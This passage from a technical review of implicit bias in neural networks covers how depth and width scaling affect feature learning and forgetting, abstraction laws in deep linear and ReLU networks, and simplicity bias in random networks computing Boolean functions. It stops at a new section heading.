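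ReLU blocks with normalized inputs add $N/(2K)$ to the stream's starting variance when the remaining constants are 1. With the usual shape, this is about 0.010 at 12 layers and 0.0013 at 96. If $N$ equalled $K$, it would be 0.5 at any depth.

Zhou and Bordelon propose to hold $N/K$ fixed instead. Suppose a network is made four times as deep, with 64 times as many weights. The usual recipe multiplies both $N$ and $M$ by four, which cuts $N/K$ to a quarter of its value. Their recipe multiplies $N$ by eight and $M$ by two, which leaves $N/K$ unchanged. A stronger multiplier could restore the randomness in a network of the usual shape, but it would have to grow by a factor of $\sqrt L$, which turns $1/L$ back into $1/\sqrt L$. It would also amplify the learned updates, so the learning rate would have to fall and the hidden features would almost freeze.

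Measurements of GPT-2 models with ordinary settings suggest that the randomness is too large to ignore. Before training, the squared changes that the blocks made to the residual stream added up to about 100 times the squared size of the input. After training, the stream moved further than independent changes of that size would have carried it, so the changes were partly coordinated by learning as well as partly random.

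In small tests on CIFAR-10 and a collection of Shakespeare's text, the fixed-ratio networks matched the training loss of the usual recipe with an estimated 20% fewer parameters. A second method, which keeps the usual shape but makes some starting weights copies of others, needed about 40% fewer. The tests measured training loss after a fixed schedule on small datasets, so the savings may not carry over to large language models or to accuracy on new data.

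The theory also allows depth to be exchanged for width. Two consecutive blocks with $M$ hidden units each can merge into one with $2M$. Both halves then take the same stream as input, so the second no longer receives the first one's correction. If each correction is small, this changes the result little. For example, 64 blocks that each multiply the stream by $1 + 1/64$ enlarge it 2.697 times, and merging them into 32 pairs enlarges it 2.677 times. Merging all 64 into one block would only double it. As long as the network stays deep, the total number of hidden units matters more than how they are divided into layers. In this regime, extra depth adds no implicit bias that extra hidden units would not.

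Real networks are not always deep enough for the exchange to be harmless. Zhou and Bordelon found that networks with the same number of parameters but different shapes performed differently on the Shakespeare text, and the lowest training loss came from putting all the hidden units into one wide block. Moving closer to the infinite-depth limit therefore doesn't necessarily improve a network.

### Depth without a multiplier, and forgetting

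When the multiplier and learning rate stay the same as layers are added, learned changes accumulate and feature learning strengthens. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) connect stronger feature learning to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses its ability on an earlier task as it learns a new one. Training on the new task changes the outputs on the old examples through the NTK between examples of the two tasks. A network whose features move a lot can also lose the features that the old task used.

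Most of the experiments used residual networks that learned the classes of an image collection a few at a time. Wider networks forgot less under the NTK parameterization, where width makes them lazier, but not under μP. The experiments then varied the strength of feature learning directly, through a constant that runs from near 0 (lazy) to 1. Forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and rose sharply above it. Overall accuracy was highest at about 0.1 at every width. When successive tasks were more alike, the best value moved towards 1.

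Earlier experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues found that extra depth, unlike extra width, worsened performance on sequences of tasks. Graldi and colleagues suggest that this happened because unscaled depth strengthened feature learning. In their own preliminary test, they scaled down the blocks as depth increased, and depth then did not change how much the networks forgot. If this interpretation is right, some differences between shallow and deep networks come from stronger feature learning rather than from depth itself, and a lower learning rate or a larger output scale would also change them.

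### Do features settle as depth grows?

With a suitable multiplier and learning rate, theory predicts that a network's features approach a limit as depth grows, as they do when width grows. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, proved this for the whole course of training in networks with one matrix per block and $a = 1/2$, under technical assumptions. Training uses each weight matrix twice, once to compute the output and once to send the error back, which makes the features and the error signals depend on each other. After the first update, this dependence persists even at infinite width. But in a network with $L$ blocks, it contributes only about $1/L^2$ per block, while the learned change contributes about $1/L$. Over 64 blocks the totals are about $1/64$ and 1, so the effect of the dependence vanishes as depth grows. The remaining difference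 from the limit shrinks as $1/L$, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data followed this trend.

Zhou and Bordelon tested convergence in networks with two matrices per block, also on CIFAR-10. They increased the residual stream's width, the hidden width and the depth together, and compared each network with the largest ones. After one pass through the data, the differences in the outputs and in the similarities between different images' final features shrank almost in inverse proportion to depth. Later in training, the differences still shrank as the networks grew.

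Features can therefore stay consistent across depth, but under narrower conditions than across width. The limit depends on the exponent and the shape of the network, so a deep network trained with $a = 1/2$ may learn different features from one trained with $a = 1$. The direct comparisons across depth also used small images and fairly simple networks, whereas Vyas and colleagues tested width on ImageNet and Wikipedia text. For transformers, the evidence is mostly that one learning rate works at many depths. As with width, this doesn't show that the models learn the same function.

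## Deep linear networks: when depth makes representations more abstract

The scaling rules for depth keep a network's features changing by a similar amount however many layers it has, but they don't determine which features extra layers favour. Researchers study this in *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by several weight matrices, $f(x) = W_N \cdots W_2 W_1 x$, with no nonlinear function in between. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so extra layers don't change which functions the network can represent, as long as every layer is wide enough. Any effect of depth on the solution must therefore come from training. For this reason, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recommends these networks as a solvable model of how depth influences learning.

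### Strong patterns first

Suppose the inputs vary equally in every direction. The correlations between inputs and targets then split into independent patterns, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output with some strength $\sigma$. Training has to raise the product's own strength $p$ along each pattern to $\sigma$. If the $N$ layers share this strength equally, each contributes a factor of $p^{1/N}$. Gradient descent changes each factor in proportion to the remaining error $\sigma - p$ and to the product of the other factors, $p^{1-1/N}$. The change then passes through those same factors on its way to the output. Adding up all $N$ layers gives

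$$\frac{dp}{dt} = N\, p^{\,2-2/N}\,(\sigma - p).$$

With a single matrix, the factor in front of the error is 1, so the network removes the same fraction of the error on every pattern in a given time. With two or more matrices, a pattern grows slowly while it is still weak in the network, and a pattern with a larger $\sigma$ gets a lead that keeps widening. Suppose two patterns have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001. When the network has learned half of the stronger one, it has learned 50% of the weaker one with a single matrix, about 4% with two and 0.7% with three.

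In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved these dynamics and found that the error plateaus for long periods and then drops rapidly, much as it does in simulations of nonlinear networks. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), later work used the same theory to reproduce how children come to distinguish finer categories as they grow.

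Both patterns in the example eventually reach full strength at any depth, so the order of learning affects the final solution only if training stops early or the data allow more than one solution. A table with missing entries, for example, can be filled in many ways. If one or two strong patterns are enough to match the known entries, the error disappears while the other patterns are still tiny, and the finished table has low rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that adding matrices to the product strengthens this tendency toward low rank and often recovers the missing entries more accurately. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) reports that training favors low rank over small norms in both shallow and deep products.

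The mechanism is the same as in the deeper diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues, except that it acts on patterns instead of single inputs. As in those networks, it needs small starting weights. According to *Adaptive and Implicit Regularization for Matrix Completion* (2022), the preference for low rank does not appear in lazy training.

### Measuring abstraction

A network can be low-rank without being abstract. For example, a rank-one hidden layer could encode only whether an object is "a red square or a blue circle", which on its own gives no information about shape. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) used linear networks to work out when hidden layers become abstract and how depth affects this.

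The training data have two binary concepts, called shape and colour, and equal numbers of examples of all four combinations. The network sees red circles and blue squares during training, so the data are not ambiguous. The theory describes how the network's hidden layers encode the two concepts, but it doesn't predict which of two rules the network would learn if both always agreed on the training data.

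The direction that encodes shape among red objects is the average hidden activity for red squares minus the average for red circles. The direction for blue objects is computed the same way. The *abstraction score* $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and $-1$ if they are opposite.

Write $s = +1$ for squares and $-1$ for circles, and $c = +1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The average activity for each combination is then a sum of four parts:

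$$\mu(s,c) = \mu_0 + s\,\mu_S + c\,\mu_C + s c\,\mu_{SC}.$$

The vector $\mu_S$ is the *signal mode*, the part of the shape direction that doesn't depend on colour. The vector $\mu_{SC}$ is the *interaction mode*, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. The shape direction is $2(\mu_S + \mu_{SC})$ for red objects and $2(\mu_S - \mu_{SC})$ for blue ones. If the two modes are at right angles, the score depends only on the ratio of their squared lengths:

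$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|\mu_{SC}\|^2}{\|\mu_S\|^2}.$$

For example, if $\mu_S = (3, 0)$ and $\mu_{SC} = (0, 1)$, the two shape directions are $(6, 2)$ and $(6, -2)$, the ratio $\nu$ is $1/9$, and the abstraction score is 0.8. The same formula gives the abstraction scores of inputs and targets.

The score matters to people who use simple classifiers to read concepts out of networks. Yang and colleagues show that if a linear classifier learns to recognize shape from red objects only and is then tested on blue ones, with its threshold re-centred, its error rate is approximately $\Phi(-k\alpha)$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $k$ compares the distance between blue squares and blue circles with the spread of individual examples. If $k = 2$, the error is about 2% at $\alpha = 1$, 16% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50% at $\alpha = 0$, which is the same as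 guessing. When $\alpha$ is negative, the classifier does worse than guessing.

### One hidden layer

Yang and colleagues make three main assumptions to get exact solutions.

- *The output weights are always at their optimum for the current hidden layer.* This is the limit in which the output layer learns much faster than the rest. In simulations that trained both layers at the same speed, abstraction followed a different path early on but ended at a similar level.
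- *The similarity between two different examples depends only on whether they share a shape, a colour, both or neither.* This two-factor symmetry keeps the modes separate, so each one grows independently of the others. Random starting weights satisfy it approximately when the hidden layer is wide.
- *In networks with several hidden layers, every layer amplifies a given mode by the same factor.* Layers that start balanced in this way stay balanced.

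The network minimizes squared error plus a penalty of strength $1/\gamma$ on the squared output weights. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a mode in the hidden layer, and let $x$ and $y$ be its strengths in the inputs and targets. With one hidden layer, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\, x y\, \lambda}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}.$$

While $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $xy$. Once $\lambda$ is large, the growth slows but never stops, because stronger hidden activity lets the output weights shrink and so reduces the penalty. In this late phase $\lambda^2$ rises at a steady rate proportional to $xy$, so each mode ends up with a strength proportional to $\sqrt{xy}$. The final ratio of interaction to signal is therefore the geometric mean of the ratios in the inputs, $\nu_x$, and in the targets, $\nu_y$:

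$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

One of the paper's simulations used $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, which correspond to abstraction scores of 0.44 for the inputs and 0.85 for the targets. The law gives a final score of 0.70. Abstraction ended at the same value in runs with starting scales from 10 down to $10^{-10}$.

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction mode, the product is zero and the hidden layer becomes perfectly abstract. Ordinary classification targets usually have no interaction mode, because people label features such as shape and colour separately. This result is consistent with an earlier proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that the best possible solutions to such tasks are perfectly abstract. Other tasks have targets with a strong interaction mode, such as reporting whether an object is either a red square or a blue circle.

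The law doesn't depend on the number of examples or the width of the hidden layer. More examples of the same kind strengthen the signal and interaction modes equally, so they speed up learning without changing the final solution, apart from noise in the averages.

### Adding layers

In a network with $L$ hidden layers there are $L+1$ weight matrices between the inputs and the targets. The balance assumption makes each hidden layer multiply the ratio $\nu$ by the same factor, so $\log\nu$ changes by equal steps from layer to layer. Solving the growth equation for $L$ layers shows that at the end of training, $\log\nu$ in the last hidden layer has covered $L/(L+1)$ of the way from its value in the inputs to its value in the targets. Since the inverse hyperbolic tangent of $\alpha$ is $-\tfrac12\log\nu$, the law is

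$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\infty = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y,$$

where $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the abstraction scores of the inputs and targets. With one hidden layer, this is the geometric-mean law again.

| Inputs | Targets | Last hidden layer, $L=1$ | $L=3$ | $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
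| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Depth raises the final abstraction of the last hidden layer when the targets are more abstract than the inputs, as in the top row, and lowers it when the targets are less abstract. So depth in this model makes the last hidden layer resemble the targets more and the inputs less, which doesn't always make it more abstract.

The benefit of adding layers also shrinks quickly with depth. Going from $L$ to $L+1$ layers changes $\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\infty$ by $1/((L+1)(L+2))$ of the difference between targets and inputs, so the second hidden layer contributes a sixth of that difference and the tenth contributes less than a hundredth. The score can't exceed that of the targets. If the targets are perfectly abstract, as with clean labels for each concept, networks of every depth reach 1 given enough training, so the law predicts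 no advantage for deeper networks.

The choice of layer matters as much as the number of layers. With inputs at 0.1 and targets at 0.9, the three hidden layers of the $L=3$ network end at 0.42, 0.66 and 0.81. The single hidden layer of the $L=1$ network ends at 0.66, but the first hidden layer of the $L=9$ network ends at only 0.23 because it is closer to the inputs. Comparing the early layers of a shallow and a deep network would therefore suggest that depth reduces abstraction, even though the last layers show the opposite.

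### Small starting weights

The laws describe the level of abstraction a network reaches if training continues indefinitely. With small starting weights, abstraction can stay far above that level for a long time. Yang and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer, provided the scores of the inputs and targets add up to more than zero and the network starts below its final score.

The reason is the order of learning described above. While both modes are tiny, each grows exponentially, and the interaction mode's growth rate is $\nu_x\nu_y$ times that of the signal mode. In the simulation with $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, that product is about 0.03, so the interaction mode grows by only 24% while the signal mode grows a thousandfold. If the two modes start at equal strength, abstraction rises from 0 to about 0.998 over that period. Later the signal mode slows down, the interaction mode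 narrows the gap, and abstraction falls to 0.70.

Smaller starting weights give the signal mode more room to grow before it slows, so abstraction peaks closer to 1. The time that abstraction stays near 1 grows with the logarithm of $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the starting strength of the signal mode, so each tenfold cut in $\kappa$ adds about the same amount of time. With large starting weights, abstraction never rises noticeably above its final value.

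With very small starting weights and a fixed training time, a network can therefore look permanently abstract even though the law predicts a much lower eventual score. This case is probably more relevant in practice, since training time is always limited. It also makes the depth law a less reliable guide to real networks, because a shallow network that stops training near its peak abstraction can be more abstract than a deep one that has converged.

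### What nonlinearities do

In a nonlinear network, abstraction can be measured either in the units' summed inputs or in their responses to those sums. Yang and colleagues proved a result, which they call the *attenuation law*, for a very wide hidden layer whose units apply either the S-shaped function erf or any version of ReLU that lets a fraction of negative values through. In such a layer, the abstraction score of the responses equals the score of the summed inputs times a factor between 0 and 1, so the responses are never more abstract than the sums.

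Two ReLU units are enough to show the effect. One receives the sum $s + c$ and the other $s - c$. The sums are $(2, 0)$ for a red square, $(0, -2)$ for a red circle, $(0, 2)$ for a blue square and $(-2, 0)$ for a blue circle. The shape direction is $(2, 2)$ for both colours, so the abstraction score is 1. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves $(2, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$. The shape direction is now $(2, 0)$ for red objects and $(0, 2)$ for blue ones, and the score falls to 0. Each unit now responds to shape for only one colour, because the other colour keeps its sum at or below zero. A very wide layer with many different units loses less abstraction. If its sums contain only shape and colour, in equal strength, the paper's formula for ReLU gives a fall from 1 to about 0.47.

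The nonlinearity also changes what the network learns. Networks with a gentle erf function end close to the score that the linear law predicts, but in ReLU networks the inputs have more influence and the targets less. When the targets have no interaction mode, a linear network becomes perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues found that the sums in a ReLU network do so only if the interaction mode in the inputs is also no stronger than the signal mode. As that interaction mode becomes very strong, the score goes to $-1$, so the direction that represents "square" for red objects represents "circle" for blue ones. This analysis assumes that shape and colour are equally strong. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weaker influence of targets may help ReLU-like networks learn to predict the next word, where the targets are noisy but the inputs have a lot of structure.

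The nonlinear theory covers only networks with a single hidden layer. The depth law and the attenuation law have opposite effects when the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and no one has yet proved which effect is larger in a deep ReLU network.

### Tests on trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested the depth law on small residual networks trained on images of red or blue cubes and spheres, with the floor and wall colours and the object's size and orientation varying at random. The targets included an interaction mode a quarter as strong as the signal mode, which gives them an abstraction score of 0.6. Networks with 2, 4, 6 and 8 residual blocks trained for 50 passes through the data, with 20 random starts each. After training, the last layer was more abstract in deeper networks, and in the eight-block networks abstraction also rose from layer to layer. In a separate test with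 two blocks and nearly clean targets, peak abstraction during training fell as the variance of the starting weights rose from 0.03 to 30.

These results agree with the linear theory even though the networks had ReLU units and residual connections. But the experiment used the same learning rate at every depth and did not shrink the blocks as it added them. Extra blocks can strengthen feature learning under those conditions, as Graldi and colleagues suggested in their study of forgetting. The test of starting weights shows that the strength of feature learning also affects abstraction, so stronger feature learning may partly explain why the deeper networks became more abstract. The experiment also had no targets less abstract than the inputs, so the law's prediction that depth can reduce abstraction remains untested in nonlinear networks.

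Tests on large models have mainly examined nonlinearities. Yang and colleagues showed the same cubes and spheres to a 24-block version of DINOv3, an image transformer from Meta, and found that the abstraction of shape rose through the network. They then replaced the nonlinearity in one block at a time with a function that returns its input unchanged. In every case, abstraction after that block rose or stayed the same. Abstraction similarly rose between two stages of processing in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, where the scores for "has limbs" and "is natural" were about 0.68 higher in the later area.

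For the language experiment, the researchers used Gemma 4 E2B, an open model from Google with 35 blocks. Each of 18 concepts was a pair of languages, such as English and Spanish, represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". The researchers subtracted the model's final activity for one word from its activity for the other, and used the average cosine similarity between these differences as the abstraction score. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for all 18 concepts. The average accuracy of classifiers trained to distinguish the languages on 40 of the word pairs and tested on the other 40 rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell for one language pair, French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

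The change in abstraction is consistent, but the practical gain is small. The classifiers were more than 94% accurate even when the abstraction score was only about 0.2, so people can still read a concept out of a model with a low score when they can train on many examples of it. The formula for transfer describes a harder case, where the classifier has seen the concept in only one context.

The DINOv3 and Gemma experiments don't test whether larger models are more abstract, because each used a single model. The theory includes a rise in abstraction from layer to layer within one network, but that rise would also occur in many networks where adding layers didn't change how abstract the last layer was. A direct test would compare models that differ only in their number of layers, with the strength of feature learning held constant, and would measure how abstract their inputs and targets are.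 Without those two measurements, the theory can't predict whether the deeper model should be more or less abstract.

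## Random networks on Boolean functions: does size strengthen the preference for simple functions?

Deep linear networks show which patterns training picks up first, but they can represent only linear functions. Another way to study implicit bias is to skip training and look at which functions a nonlinear network computes when its weights are random. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, using a network with seven inputs and one output, all 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each.

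A *Boolean function* of seven binary inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of their $2^7 = 128$ possible settings, so we can write it as a string of 128 binary digits. There are $2^{128}$ such strings, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each string appeared. They call the mapping from the network's weights to the function it computes the *parameter-function map*.

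If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The function in place $r$ on the list, ordered from most to least frequent, had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

So about one draw in 89 gives the most common function, and about one in 890 gives the tenth most common. The formula has no adjustable constants, and the distribution of the random weights had little effect on the fit. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are enough to check it only for about the hundred million most common functions.

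The frequent functions were all simple. The main measure was *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which is based on the number of distinct chunks that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string. A string of 128 zeros needs very few, while a string of coin flips needs many. Results were similar for two other kinds of measure, the length of a short logical formula for the function and how often the output changes when one or two inputs flip. The compressed length depends on the order in which the 128 settings are listed, an example of the dependence on language that Sterkenburg and colleagues point out.

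### Why the common functions are simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for a wide class of input-output maps:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of the function $f$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

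The idea behind the bound is that a probable function can be described briefly. If a function has a probability of 1/1,000, an efficient code can identify it in about 10 bits, and anyone who knows the network's design can work out the code and recover the function. The shortest description of the function is therefore at most about 10 bits plus a description of the design, which is short because a network repeats the same few operations. If the design takes 20 bits to describe, a function that needs 100 bits must have a probability far below 1/1,000.

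The bound only sets an upper limit on each function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare. It also doesn't prove that networks have any bias, because it would hold even if all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, each with probability $2^{-128}$.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that a bias exists in the simplest case, the *perceptron*, a network with no hidden layer that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Let $T$ be the number of input settings for which the output is 1. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero and there is no added constant, every value of $T$ from 0 to $2^n - 1$ has the same probability, $2^{-n}$.

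The case of two inputs shows why. Suppose the first weight is larger in absolute value than the second. The four combinations of signs are equally likely. If both weights are negative, the output is never 1, so $T = 0$. If only the second is positive, the output is 1 only for the input (0, 1), so $T = 1$. If only the first is positive, $T = 2$, and if both are, $T = 3$. Each count therefore has a probability of 1/4. Only one function has $T = 0$, so it gets the full 1/4, while the probability of $T = 1$ is split between two functions, depending on which weight is larger. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128, and the seven functions with $T = 1$ share another 1/128.

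Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low *entropy*. The entropy of a Boolean function is highest when it outputs 1 for half of its inputs, and zero when it gives the same output for all of them. Low entropy implies a short description, but a function with a short description can have high entropy. For example, a function with the output string 010101... is very simple but has the highest possible entropy.

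### From random weights to trained networks

The probability $P(f)$ is a *prior*, the chance of each function before the network sees any data. If training amounted to drawing random weights repeatedly until they fitted the training set $S$, the chance of ending with a function $f$ that fits would be $P(f)/P(S)$, where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Two functions that both fit $S$ would therefore turn up in proportion to their priors.

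A perceptron trained on the red squares and blue circles shows how random sampling compares with gradient descent. With colour written as $\pm 2$ and shape as $\pm 1$, the weights fit the training pictures whenever $2w_c + w_s$ is positive. If the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, about 70% of the settings that fit also assign the red circle to A. Gradient descent on the linear model, starting from zero, assigns it to A every time. Both procedures favour colour, but random sampling sometimes follows shape instead.

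Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two procedures on the seven-input network. They trained it from many random starts on 118 of the 128 settings, and calculated the sampling probabilities from a *Gaussian process*, which describes an infinitely wide random network. The frequencies of individual functions agreed closely, with some scatter. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent could not fit the data, so they used Adam and a variant of gradient descent that shows the network difficult examples more often. The agreement was much worse when the calculation assumed random weights with a smaller variance.

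A second test used the prior to limit the error on new examples. If training samples at random from the fits, then with $m$ examples the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies approximately

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \lesssim \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}.$$

For example, if random weights fit 10,000 labels with probability $e^{-1000}$, the expected error is at most about 10%. Coin flips would match the labels with the much smaller probability $e^{-6931}$. For a convolutional network on a two-class version of MNIST, the full formula gave a limit of 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. For small colour photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the error 32.0%. When some labels were random, both the limits and the errors rose.

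These results depend on the variance chosen for the random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the weights of trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than the one in their calculations. Using the measured variance pushed the limits on error above 50%, which makes them useless for a two-class task. The researchers suggest that gradient descent may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does.

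Another difficulty with using the prior to study scale is that it is identical for a lazy network and for one that learns features. This is because multiplying a classifier's output by a positive constant never changes which class it chooses. Experiments by Yeom and colleagues showed that the constant does affect how well a trained network performs. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) reports that training approximates Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but that the match breaks down when networks learn features. The prior is therefore most useful as a guide to networks close to lazy training.

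### Ordered and chaotic networks

If a preference for simple functions explains why networks do well on new data, weakening the preference should make them do worse. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it in ten-layer tanh networks with 40 units per layer by varying $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation that sets the size of the starting weights.

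With small weights, the network is in an *ordered* regime, where the activity from two different inputs becomes more similar with each layer. When $\sigma_w$ rises above about 1, the network enters a *chaotic* regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. A deep chaotic network can give unrelated labels to two nearly identical inputs, so the functions it computes tend to look random.

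The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 input settings, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data. At $\sigma_w = 1$, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. At $\sigma_w = 8$, training typically found functions more complex than the target, and the networks made many more errors on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

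Even the chaotic network had a strong bias by ordinary standards. Its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so complex functions have an enormous advantage in numbers. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, the probability of getting some function of complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) \propto 2^K \cdot 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}.$$

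With $a = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which roughly matches the result for the $\sigma_w = 1$ network. A slightly weaker bias makes complex functions dominate. With $a = 0.9$, functions of complexity 120 are collectively about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

The training data then rule out functions that make mistakes on them. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so a function with 10% errors fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by $P(K)$ and predicted the complexity of the functions that training found well, at both values of $\sigma_w$. On ambiguous data, the colour rule and the shape rule both have $\epsilon = 0$, so their probabilities under this formula differ only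 through the prior.

The effect of the starting weights depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit. In ReLU networks, the prior barely changed with $\sigma_w$, which sets the scale of the starting weights. Having many weights therefore does not guarantee simplicity bias, and its strength can differ greatly between networks with the same width and depth.

### Adding layers and units

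Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers, again with 40 units per layer, using a million random draws for each. Complex functions became more common as depth increased from zero to two hidden layers, probably because the networks could represent more of them. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, can compute at most $2^{49}$ of the $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven inputs. Beyond two layers, the range of functions hardly grew, and the distribution shifted towards simpler ones.

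Mingard and colleagues (2019) proved a related trend for infinitely wide ReLU networks. Without added constants, each extra layer lowers the average entropy of the random functions or leaves it unchanged, for any set of inputs. With added constants, this holds if their variance is large enough, and otherwise only beyond a certain depth.

Depth strengthens the preference for simple functions because each random ReLU layer makes the activity for different inputs more alike. For two inputs at right angles, the cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three very wide layers. The chance that the network gives both inputs the same label rises from 50% with no hidden layer to about 60%, 66% and 71%. At great depth, almost all the probability goes to the two constant functions, which give every input the same label.

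This form of preference for simplicity is rather unhelpful, and we can't use it to predict which of two useful rules a deeper network will choose. The colour rule and the shape rule each put two of the four kinds of picture in class A, so they have the same entropy. Ordinary networks also aren't always this close to constant functions. Mingard and colleagues cite an argument that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the activity of each unit, makes constant functions less likely.

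Extra depth strengthens simplicity bias in plain ReLU networks but weakens it in chaotic tanh networks. When Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and extra layers both pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime and increased their errors. According to the 2019 paper, networks far into this regime can lose the bias altogether, so that all functions appear equally likely, although this probably can't happen with ReLU.

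Width seems to matter less. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can represent every function, adding parameters should hardly change the prior, because the bound depends mainly on the function's complexity. This is not a proof, since $a$ and $b$ may vary between networks. But the Gaussian process formula for infinite width closely matched the frequencies from a network with two hidden layers of 784 units on ten MNIST images. The 2025 paper reports that the formula also matched trained networks of 40 units similarly well, and concludes that size is not an important factor in why networks generalize in the first place.

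That conclusion is about differences of many orders of magnitude. A change in width that took the odds of colour over shape from 1:1 to 10:1 would barely show on a scale that covers 38 orders of magnitude, but it would raise the chance that the network assigns the red circle to A from 50% to 91%. None of the width comparisons tested for an effect of this size.

### Two arguments about capacity

A common argument holds that larger networks should prefer simple functions more strongly. It assumes that simple functions occupy a larger share of the possible weights than complex ones do, that this share grows with network size, and that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their shares.

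The experiments above support the first premise, and the third holds approximately in some networks. The second, which concerns size, doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a simple function restricts 10 weights, a complex one restricts 20, and each restriction rules out half of a weight's possible values. The simple function is then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common. Adding a thousand weights that affect neither function leaves this ratio unchanged. The bias grows only if the new weights create proportionally more new ways to compute the simple function than the complex one. The entropy theorem establishes something like this for extra ReLU layers at infinite width, but there is no comparable result for extra units.

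The opposing argument is that larger networks can represent complex or memorized solutions, so their preference for simple ones should weaken. The premise about what larger networks can represent is true. Mingard and colleagues show that one hidden layer of $2^{n-1}$ ReLU units, or 64 when $n = 7$, can compute any Boolean function of $n$ inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on random labels and showed that they can memorize their training sets.

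Extra units can also make a complex rule more likely relative to a simple one. Suppose that one rule needs a single unit of a special kind, a second rule needs two different special units, and each kind occurs by chance in one unit out of a thousand. A network with 10 units has the unit for the first rule about 1% of the time and both units for the second about 0.009% of the time, so the first rule is about 110 times as likely to be available. With 100 units, the figures are about 10% and 0.9%, and the ratio falls to about 10. Edelman and colleagues studied this effect of lucky units in sparse parity, where it helped the network find the correct rule.

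But training does not necessarily find a solution just because it is available. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit, then raising the limit. Raising it beyond the complexity of the target made little difference to the errors on new inputs for the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, but the errors grew steadily for a learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit. Access to complex functions did harm only when the bias towards simple ones was weak. The test changed the range of functions without changing the network, though, and adding units could also change the prior. It also didn't cover mixed solutions, such as a network that uses a shortcut feature and memorizes the few examples that contradict it.

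### Do larger networks converge?

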